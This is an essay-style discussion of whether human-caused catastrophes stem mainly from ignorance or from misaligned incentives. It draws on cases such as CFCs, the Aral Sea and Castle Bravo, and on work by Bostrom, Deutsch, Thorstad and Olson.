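# Ignorance or bad incentives: what causes self-inflicted catastrophes

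## The question and the ideas it needs

A self-inflicted catastrophe is large-scale harm that people bring about through their own actions, whether or not anyone intended it. A famine caused by government policy is one example, and human extinction through a weapon or a failed experiment would be the extreme case. People who study these events disagree about their root cause. Some think humanity mostly gets into danger through ignorance. Others think the people involved often know enough but take the risk anyway because of competition, private gain or political reward.

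Two cases from the twentieth century show the difference. In the 1930s manufacturers began to produce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. For about forty years nobody connected them with damage to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the early 1970s the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina pieced together ideas that others had overlooked, according to BBVA OpenMind, a popular-science site.

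Over much of the same period, Soviet planners were diverting the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to irrigate cotton. By 1989 the sea was getting one-eighth of the water it had received in 1960 and had lost two-thirds of its volume, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Death of The Aral Sea*. Soviet experts thought the sea worth sacrificing when work on the Kara Kum Canal began in 1954, according to National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*. Sources differ somewhat on what the planners considered. Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* says they expected harm to the sea but didn't foresee the dust storms that followed. Multinational Monitor (1990) says they ignored the effect on the sea altogether, although several scientists had warned that it would shrink. In both accounts, the planners went ahead when they knew or could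 have known that the diversion would harm the sea.

"Self-inflicted" excludes what ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, calls exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact. Humans have never gone extinct, so the evidence has to come from smaller disasters and from near misses, which could have become catastrophes but did not. Near misses are hard to assess. The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that scholars still dispute how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, even though formerly secret archives are now open.

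### Ignorance

Ignorance here means lacking a true belief that would have mattered to the decision. This covers at least three situations, which need different remedies.

Sometimes nobody knows about the danger. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would react. According to Bostrom, the lithium-7 contributed even more energy, the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Only more research could have helped. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call such a risk "unseen" when a few people can trigger it and "latent" when it takes many. Their example of a latent risk is asbestos, which was widely used before anyone realised that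 it damaged health.

Sometimes someone knows about a problem but the decision-maker does not. The geographer Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, gives the example of a timber company that owns forest in Montana but has its headquarters in Seattle, where executives may not realise that they have a weed problem. The same thing happens with graver dangers. The sociologist Barry Turner read 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years and found that disasters built up over long periods while warning signals went unnoticed. According to Choo's summary in *Organizational disasters* (2008), the relevant information was often buried in irrelevant material or came to light only at the moment of crisis. More research would do little in such cases, because the information already exists and has to reach the decision-maker.

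Sometimes the decision-maker hears the warning but does not believe it. In 2000 a medical journal published a trial by the drug company Merck in which patients on its painkiller Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a rival drug, naproxen. Merck responded that naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after more than 80 million patients had taken it. Yet Choo also quotes Merck's chief scientist telling colleagues by e-mail that the risks "are clearly there". So it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of Merck's response was sincere doubt, how much was convenient doubt, and how much was unwillingness to act on a belief.

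A single disaster can mix these situations. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, after foam had struck it during launch. Staff had asked three times for images of the damage, but managers refused, partly because they did not think foam could critically threaten the shuttle and partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels.

### Misaligned incentives

Incentives are misaligned when an actor gains by doing what harms the group. Until 1971, Diamond says, mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds because no state law made them clean up. The companies understood their position. Economists call the resulting damage an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who acts. Diamond adds that such arrangements last partly because a few winners make large, immediate profits, while each of the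 many losers would gain too little from a change to fight for it.

Protection against a shared danger has the opposite problem, since outsiders benefit without paying. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so people tend to supply too little of it. Suppose that a system for detecting new diseases costs 10 and is worth 2 to each of twenty countries. It is worth 40 in all, but no country would buy it alone. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, treats the survival of the species as a global public good. In its notation, the marginal social benefit of effort *M* spent on reducing the danger exceeds the marginal private benefit, MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*), and each government has reason to hope that others will pay. The gap is wider because future generations have the most to lose and can neither vote nor bargain.

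Game theory helps show when more information could get people out of such a situation. For example, two countries might each be deciding whether to hold back a dangerous technology or push ahead with it. The table shows the payoffs to one country, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | The other holds back | The other pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **This country pushes ahead** | 2 | 1 |

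With these numbers, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other does. If the other holds back, a country gets 3 by holding back and 2 by pushing ahead. If the other pushes ahead, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pushing ahead. Let *p* be the probability, in one country's estimation, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average and pushing ahead is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. Two countries that both prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing if each underestimates the chance that the other will hold back.

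If the 2 becomes a 4, pushing ahead alone brings a real advantage. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Pushing ahead is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is 1 more than 3*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even perfect knowledge of the other side's plans does not help. Promises do not help much either, because each country would gain by breaking its promise if the other kept to the deal. This is a commitment problem, and solving it requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

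People can misjudge the payoff that determines which of the two games they are in. Bostrom remarks that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Planners who overlook it will overestimate what they could gain by striking first, and may see a prisoner's dilemma when the true payoffs are those of a coordination game.

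### Two working tests

Two thought experiments help separate the causes. In the knowledge counterfactual, the actors know the facts but their incentives are unchanged. In the incentive counterfactual, their interests are aligned but their beliefs are unchanged. The question in each case is whether the harm would still have happened.

Imagine five factories around a lake, each discharging a solvent that makes people ill, though nobody knows it does. Only the five owners' families drink the water. Each factory's discharge does 100 of damage a year, spread equally over the families, so each owner's family bears 20 of the damage from his own factory. Treating the solvent would cost each factory 50. If all five discharge it untreated, each family suffers 100 of damage. If all five treat it, each pays 50 and nobody falls ill.

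If the owners learn everything but nothing else changes, an owner who counts only his own costs sees that stopping would cost him 50 and save him 20, so he keeps dumping. If the owners stay ignorant but each becomes liable for all the damage he does, he expects to owe nothing, so he still dumps. Ending the harm requires both knowledge and liability.

The cause is clearer with other numbers. If treatment costs 10 instead of 50, information is enough to prevent the illness, so ignorance explains it. If treatment costs 50 and the owners have known about the poison for years, more information would not help, but liability for the full 100 would make treatment the cheaper choice, so the incentives are to blame. These tests are much harder to apply to real disasters than to an invented lake, because the costs are not given.

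Bostrom uses something close to the incentive counterfactual when he defines an accidental catastrophe. He counts a catastrophe as accidental only if the key actors would have gone ahead even when adequately coordinated, because they falsely believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. His example is a worry from 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations at the time indicated that it would not. But suppose they had left a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get one first. If the explosion had then ended life on Earth, the outcome would have been unintended, but ignorance alone would not have caused it.

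### Why the diagnosis matters

In the lake example, a chemist with a leaflet can end the poisoning if treatment costs 10, but not if it costs 50. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also match remedies to causes. For unseen and latent risks, they recommend regular scanning for new hazards, and organisations that carry warnings to the people who decide. For "commons" risks, where many people know of the damage and cause it anyway, they recommend institutions and customs that support cooperation. If most catastrophes come from commons risks, better knowledge will prevent fewer of them than people hope, whether it comes from scientists, intelligence agencies or AI systems that help people to forecast and reason.

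Remedies for bad incentives can also fail. After Montana passed a clean-up law in 1971, mining companies found they could extract the ore and declare bankruptcy before the clean-up was due. The law made them responsible for the clean-up, but they still gained by abandoning it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that penalties may also create ignorance, because people who fear blame have a motive to conceal what they know.

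How long a remedy lasts matters as much as whether it works. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Halving the danger for ten years raises that to only 38 per cent, while halving it permanently raises it to 61 per cent. This is the argument for removing a cause instead of delaying its effects. Other defences are still useful, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want money spent on response and recovery too, because prevention will sometimes fail.

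Removing the cause may take more than one step. In 1974, Rowland and Molina's finding about CFCs ended the ignorance of those who accepted it, but it met with widespread scepticism, according to UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency. UNEP credits the ozone layer's recovery to decades of action under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

Ignorance and misaligned incentives do not explain every failure either. Diamond describes poor fishermen who use dynamite and cyanide on tropical reefs because their children need food today, even though they know they are destroying their future livelihood. He also allows for problems that people see and try to solve but cannot.

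Four positions on the root cause have defenders:

- Ignorance comes first, and it may even shape the incentives: Scheall, in *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers*, argues that politicians drift towards the goals they know how to reach.
- Incentives come first, because races, externalities and undersupplied public goods lead well-informed actors into disaster.
- Organisations and complex technology come first, as in the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of the "normal accident", one that a complex system in which failures spread quickly will eventually produce even when its operators take care.
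- Incentives produce the ignorance, through strategic ignorance (avoiding information because having it would be costly or would oblige one to act) and manufactured doubt (creating or exaggerating uncertainty to delay action), and where that happens, as Williams, in *Motivated Ignorance*, argues, spreading more facts cannot be the cure.

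## The case that ignorance is the root cause

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many of humanity's dangers come from science and technology, but more fundamentally from people having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), a critical paper by a philosopher, quotes him. Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and soon can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and survive what he called the time of perils, while others perish.

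The philosopher Toby Ord takes up Sagan's argument and estimates the risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) at one in six by 2100, and the chance of one from natural causes at only one in ten thousand over the next century. These are his own judgements, but if they are roughly right, almost all of the danger is self-inflicted. Ord compares humanity to a young agent that has yet to acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. He thinks a group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person doesn't.

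"Wisdom" here covers at least knowledge, judgement and concern for the future. Imagine the mayor of a town below a cracked dam. She may not know about the crack. She may know about it but wrongly judge that the dam will hold for a century. Or she may correctly expect it to fail in twenty years and leave it alone because she will have retired by then. An inspection would help in the first case and a good engineer's advice in the second. Neither would help in the third, because she already knows what she needs to know and doesn't care enough about the future. Ord's list mixes these, since prudence is mostly about judgement and compassion is about caring. Sagan's surviving civilisations also need more than an understanding of their situation, because they have to agree on the limits and enforce them.

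### Two calculations about bombs

The nuclear weapons programme offers two cases in which people really did lack a fact. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures unprecedented in Earth's history, similar to those at the centre of the Sun. He worried that the heat might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water. According to Bostrom, Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, saw the importance of this immediately. He told his superior and ordered further calculations. Such a reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the surroundings carry it away, and the calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed the prediction.

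This is roughly how the remedy for ignorance ought to work. Someone thought of the danger before the experiment, the person in charge listened, and the calculation took little effort compared with what was at stake. But the answer didn't require anyone to give up the bomb, so the episode is weak evidence about what the project's leaders would have done with an unwelcome result.

The prediction for the Castle Bravo test of 1954, by contrast, was wrong. The United States had planned a secret trial of an early hydrogen bomb that used lithium. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb's lithium-7 also reacted and the yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout caused an international incident. The scientists' margin of error covered uncertainty about the reaction they expected but not the lithium-7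 reaction, which they had ruled out, so repeating the same calculation more carefully would not have warned them.

Bostrom remarks that humanity was lucky that the mistaken calculation was the one about Castle Bravo's yield, and not the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If nuclear explosions could ignite the atmosphere, and if that fact had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. He calls this imaginary disaster "Castle Bravissimo".

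Ignorance explains much of the harm that the real accident did to the islanders and the fishing crew. If the scientists had known about lithium-7 and the Cold War had been unchanged, the United States would presumably still have tested a hydrogen bomb, but it could have built a smaller one or cleared a larger area. Ignorance doesn't explain why anyone was testing such weapons. The two superpowers would have had much less reason to test them if their interests had been aligned.

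### Disasters that coordination would not prevent

Bostrom distinguishes technologies that are dangerous purely because people don't know the risk from those that are dangerous because of incentives or the number of people with access. In the first case, which he calls a "Type-0" vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who discover the technology will by default devastate civilisation inadvertently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

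"Inadvertently" includes the condition described above, that well-coordinated actors would still have gone ahead. It is unclear whether Castle Bravissimo meets this condition, because of the fear of a German bomb. Bostrom gives a clearer example, a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. No rival is pressuring the physicists, who are simply wrong about what will happen.

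Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom worries that the analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. Suppose that an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, that one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk in those cases averages one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. An independent check of the assumptions would therefore be far more useful than a more precise calculation.

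Type-0 is the purest case of the ignorance view, because knowledge would prevent the disaster and aligned interests would not. It is harder to say how much of the danger is Type-0. Bostrom has to illustrate the category with a counterfactual and with an event that physicists think almost impossible. The nearest real cases, such as CFCs, are smaller.

### Deutsch's broader claim

The physicist David Deutsch goes further. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils, war included, are due to a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply what is missing. *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues for this from physics. If the laws of physics permit a change, it can be technologically impossible only because people don't know how to bring it about. A sick person, for example, is a physical object, and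 except in some cases of brain damage, no law forbids turning that object into the same person in good health, so there is a cure to find. Deutsch also assumes that the prohibitions those laws impose need not be evils. He concludes that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time".

He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that civilisation can survive but that there is no guarantee it will.

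Deutsch uses "knowledge" unusually broadly, to mean any information that captures something true and useful about the world, including the information in genes and ways of living together. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Walker hosted, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he gave the example of "traditions of criticism", the customs that allow a society to challenge its own ideas and remain stable. People once had seemingly conclusive arguments that this could never work, such as that if everyone could vote, 51 per cent would tax the other 49 per cent into starvation. That didn't happen, and Deutsch regards the arrangements that made criticism workable as a discovery of the Enlightenment.

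With "knowledge" in this sense, Deutsch can count bad incentives as a kind of ignorance. Perfect information about each other's plans could not help the two countries in the prisoner's dilemma, but Deutsch can reply that they do not yet know how to build an inspection system that catches cheats. If they have a good design and one of them refuses to sign, he can say that nobody knows how to persuade it. He argues similarly in his story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that year the prisoner might escape, learn a conjuring trick or talk the king into repealing the law. Although a tyrant wants the prisoner dead, Deutsch says that the evil the prisoner faces is ultimately insufficient knowledge.

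It is hard to think of a disaster that could count against the claim that ignorance is the root cause, because there will always be something the people involved didn't know, if only how to talk one another out of it. This would not trouble Deutsch much. He told Harris that testability distinguishes science from other fields, and that philosophical theories can be meaningful without it. In his view, we should judge ideas by whether they are good explanations.

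That seems fair, but the claim has a different weakness. It fits all catastrophes equally well. It gives the same explanation for the makers of CFCs, who didn't suspect the danger, as for the Soviet planners who thought the Aral Sea worth sacrificing. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund chemists or inspectors. An incentive theorist could likewise say that whenever people were ignorant, nobody had rewarded them enough for finding out. The two sides can disagree only if "knowledge" means knowledge of the danger and of the available options, with the existing rewards and institutions held fixed.

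Deutsch is still right that institutions are inventions and that somebody has to work out how to make them. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, defend a more modest version of this view. They think it is too narrow to treat catastrophic risk purely as a coordination problem, because game-theoretic models typically have a few kinds of player and fixed rules, while real societies contain many kinds of people and change their rules. They would rather ask how well groups process information scattered among their members. In the experiments they review, a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in how well small groups performed on tasks ranging from brainstorming to negotiation. The way members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. So groups can become better at thinking, but Yang and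 Sandberg define the problem as reaching common goals, which leaves out cases where the goals conflict.

Pinker pressed Deutsch on this point when they discussed whether an intelligent machine would want its freedom. He argued, following the philosopher David Hume, that what a system wants is independent of what it knows. If he is right, learning more would not by itself make the mayor below the dam care about the people who come after her. Deutsch answered that any creative thinker runs into conflicts between goals and has to be able to revise its values. He may well be right, but people who revise their values could end up caring less about others. Deutsch told Horgan that his greatest worry is weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. In his view those people are making a mistake, but they could kill many others before they realize it.

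### Rees's reply

The astrophysicist Martin Rees debated Deutsch in London in October 2015. According to organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), a short summary of the event, Deutsch traced all problems to a lack of knowledge, while Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. In Planetary Ecology's *On the future* (2019), Rees says people already know enough to give everyone on the planet a good life, and he calls their failure to do so "a political and ethical indictment". In a talk at the RSA, a British society, he said that "intractable politics and sociology" stand in the way of a sustainable world this century, and that there is no scientific obstacle, even with present knowledge.

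A follower of Deutsch would answer that we know how to grow enough food but not how to get governments to distribute it. This answer relies on the broad sense of "ignorance", so it has the problems just described.

I think a narrower answer to Rees works better, though much of his point still holds. His examples are poverty and sustainability, where the goal is familiar and the methods exist. With a new technology, people may not know which experiment is dangerous. Castle Bravo's designers, for example, lacked knowledge about lithium-7 rather than failing to apply it. Even when someone has the relevant knowledge, the people making the decision may not have heard it or been convinced by it.

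### Whether wisdom would come in time

Thorstad objects to the Sagan and Ord argument on other grounds, complaining that neither says much about what becoming wise involves, why humanity should expect to do so, or how it would reduce the danger. The reduction also has to be very large. In a model he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds a tenth of a century's value.

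The future is worth more if the danger ends. Thorstad's "time of perils hypothesis" is that risk will stay high for some period and then fall to a low level for good. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, let *f* be the fraction by which we cut this century's risk, and let *V* be the value of the safe future that follows. The main part of the benefit is then

*r* × *f* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*.

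The first two terms give the extra chance of surviving this century, and the third is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The table shows Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by one-tenth, starting from 20 per cent, measured in units of the value of one century of human existence.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
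| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula produces it for 0.01 per cent.) The effort is enormously valuable if wisdom arrives within two centuries and lowers the risk to 0.01 per cent. If the same wisdom takes twenty centuries, most of that value is lost, because humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

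To get from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent, humanity has to cut the risk 2,000-fold. Thorstad asks how much of that cut Ord's virtues, including unity and patience, could deliver. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people that began to act for all of humanity would have twenty times as many people to protect. The two largest countries already have over 15 per cent each, so for them the factor is less than seven. He concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most about twenty times as important to those who act, far less than the argument needs. Patience is also hard to increase, because although some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

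More knowledge can also add to the danger. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, and deflecting one would require new research. But Thorstad notes that leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose such research because people could also use the technology to steer asteroids towards Earth.

Defenders can reply that Thorstad is attacking the prediction that humanity will become wise. A person can doubt that prediction and still believe that humanity is in danger because it lacks wisdom. Defenders can also argue that improvements may multiply, so that a twentyfold gain from unity and two tenfold gains from elsewhere would supply the whole 2,000. Thorstad allows that a combination of virtues might be enough, but says nobody has made the case in detail, and that still seems right. Defenders don't have to be confident, either, because even a one in ten chance of the most favourable case in the table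 would make cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth at least 16 centuries.

The twentyfold limit looks too low to me because it counts only how many people a government is trying to protect. A united world would also have no rivals to race against. If the calculations of 1942 had left some doubt, leaders with no German programme to fear could have waited for better calculations. But unity would then help by changing what the leaders stood to lose by waiting, while their beliefs about the atmosphere stayed the same.

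## The case that incentives are the root cause

People who blame incentives think the leaders of the bomb project were in a common position, where a person or group fully understands a danger but is still better off adding to it.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* imagines a pasture that any herdsman may use. Say there are thirty herdsmen, and one more cow would earn its owner $100 but do $300 of damage to the grass. All thirty share the damage equally, so the owner loses only $10 of grass and gains $90 overall. But if all thirty add a cow, each earns $100 and loses $300. Even if they all work this out in advance, each is still better off adding a cow.

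Hardin's herdsmen have no agreement to limit their cattle, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that agreeing on what to do wouldn't be enough. He says that even when the self-interested members of a large group agree unanimously about a goal and how to reach it, they won't contribute unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for contributing. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as an individual acts on his own. If Olson is right, a group can settle every factual question and still do nothing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources successfully, writes that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

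Olson made an exception for small groups, which may take some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes his logic as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If there are only two players and they can coordinate on whether to act together, neither can normally free-ride, because each can refuse to act alone.

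In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) adds that competition can remove the people who refuse to take part. He takes the name Moloch, an ancient god, from an Allen Ginsberg poem and uses it for systems that everyone hates and nobody controls. Once one competitor gains an edge by sacrificing something they all value, the others have to sacrifice it too or lose their places to someone who will. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen such scenarios in Alexander's essay. One is the dollar auction, in which the losing bidder also pays, so both bidders keep raising their offers to avoid losing what they have already bid. Formal models of technology races apply similar reasoning to competitors who skimp on safety.

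The rise of farming may be a real example on a very large scale. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* says that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence. If it is right, a band that foresaw the effects on its health and refused to farm would have lost its land anyway.

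### The arithmetic of underspending

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world 1,000, and 25 equal countries would each bear 4 per cent of the loss, or 40. Six projects could reduce the risk. Each costs 1, and each achieves half as much as the one before.

| Project | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Worth to the world | Worth to one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 40 | 1.60 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 0.80 |
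| Third | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fifth | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Sixth | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

All six projects are worth more to the world than they cost, but only the first is worth its cost to a single country. Once one country has paid for it, the other countries benefit and have no reason to fund the second. Even the first may go unfunded for a while, since a country gains 0.6 by paying for it but 1.6 if another country pays. This happens even though every government judges the danger and the projects correctly.

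If one country instead bore 15 per cent of the loss, the first three projects would be worth 6, 3 and 1.5 to it. It would fund all three, and its smaller neighbours would pay nothing. Olson noticed this pattern in small groups and called it a surprising tendency for the small to exploit the great.

Companies weigh the same costs and benefits when they decide how much to spend on protecting outsiders. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that many kinds of safety are roughly public goods, so markets undersupply them. The classic economic remedy is a tax on the harm.

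### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

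That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many actors caring a good deal about money, power or comfort, and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

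Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability depend on incentives. In Type 2a, powerful actors have both the ability and the incentive to devastate civilisation. His example, "safe first strike", is an altered version of the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could be reasonably sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Before that, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines that submarines were easy to track, that one explosion could destroy other warheads over a wider area, and that nobody could detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first would then survive almost unharmed, or expect to, and each side would have to fear that the other was reasoning the same way.

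The problem in this example is that neither side can safely rely on the other's promise to hold back. Group size isn't the cause, as it is for Olson, because there are only two main players. The change in technology is enough to make attacking more attractive, even if the leaders are no more aggressive and no worse informed than the real ones were.

In Bostrom's Type 2b, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Each car journey adds little to the warming, and people have ordinary reasons to keep driving, so they face the same incentives as the herders on Hardin's pasture, but on a global scale.

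Type 1 is harder to classify. It covers technologies that make mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 800 such people in a world of eight billion.

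Ignorance doesn't explain this danger, since the bombers know what they are doing, and more knowledge could make it worse. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. Ignorance has been protecting its inhabitants, because once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path.

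Misaligned incentives don't explain Type 1 well either. The incentives in Types 2a and 2b would tempt normal people, but a Type 1 disaster comes from people with very unusual motives, and penalties may not deter them. Bostrom's main remedy is preventive policing, which in the worst cases would mean watching everyone in the world in real time. Incentives do affect whether states provide that policing, because a lax state endangers its neighbours as well as itself.

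Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Neither has been able to show whether the technologies still to be discovered include one that would do so. But Bostrom's Types 2a and 2b do show that a well-informed world could still destroy itself.

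### Castle Bravissimo when the scientists know the odds

In Bostrom's variant of Castle Bravissimo, the leaders know of the 1 per cent chance of ignition but fear a German bomb if they wait for better calculations. An example with invented numbers shows why they might go ahead. Suppose the end of life on Earth is a loss of 1,000 and a German monopoly on the bomb is a loss of 100. If the Americans test, their expected loss is 1 per cent of 1,000, or 10. If they wait, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Germany ignores the risk and tests first. A German test would have the same expected loss of 10 from ignition, plus 99 from the 99 per cent chance that Germany gains the monopoly. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 99), or about 22. Testing is the better choice for the Americans, although both countries would be safer if they could make a binding agreement to wait.

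Bostrom says this variant fits Type 2a, except that the catastrophe is only a possibility. The scientists now estimate the danger correctly, but the rivalry still gives their leaders a reason to risk everyone's lives.

The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of ignition were 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 50 from testing and 0.2 × (50 + 95), or 29, from waiting, so the Americans would wait. They would also wait if the chance of ignition were 1 per cent but they thought Germany had only a 5 per cent chance of testing first, because the expected loss from waiting would then be about 5. Better physics or better intelligence could therefore prevent the test even if the rivalry stayed the same. Incentives explain the gamble only when the leaders' beliefs about both the atmosphere and Germany are roughly right.

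### Governments that neglect their own citizens

The arithmetic of underspending implies that a country will keep paying for protection until it stops being worthwhile for that country. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States stops well before that point. They consider a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring waterways for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

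Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the programme would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the programme's cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

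So the programme would be worth buying even for a government that cared nothing about foreigners or future generations. Free-riding between countries can't fully explain why the United States hasn't bought it, though free-riding could explain why a more expensive programme would be neglected. Shulman and Thornley note that, on their cautious figures, paying $1 trillion for the same reduction would be too much for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

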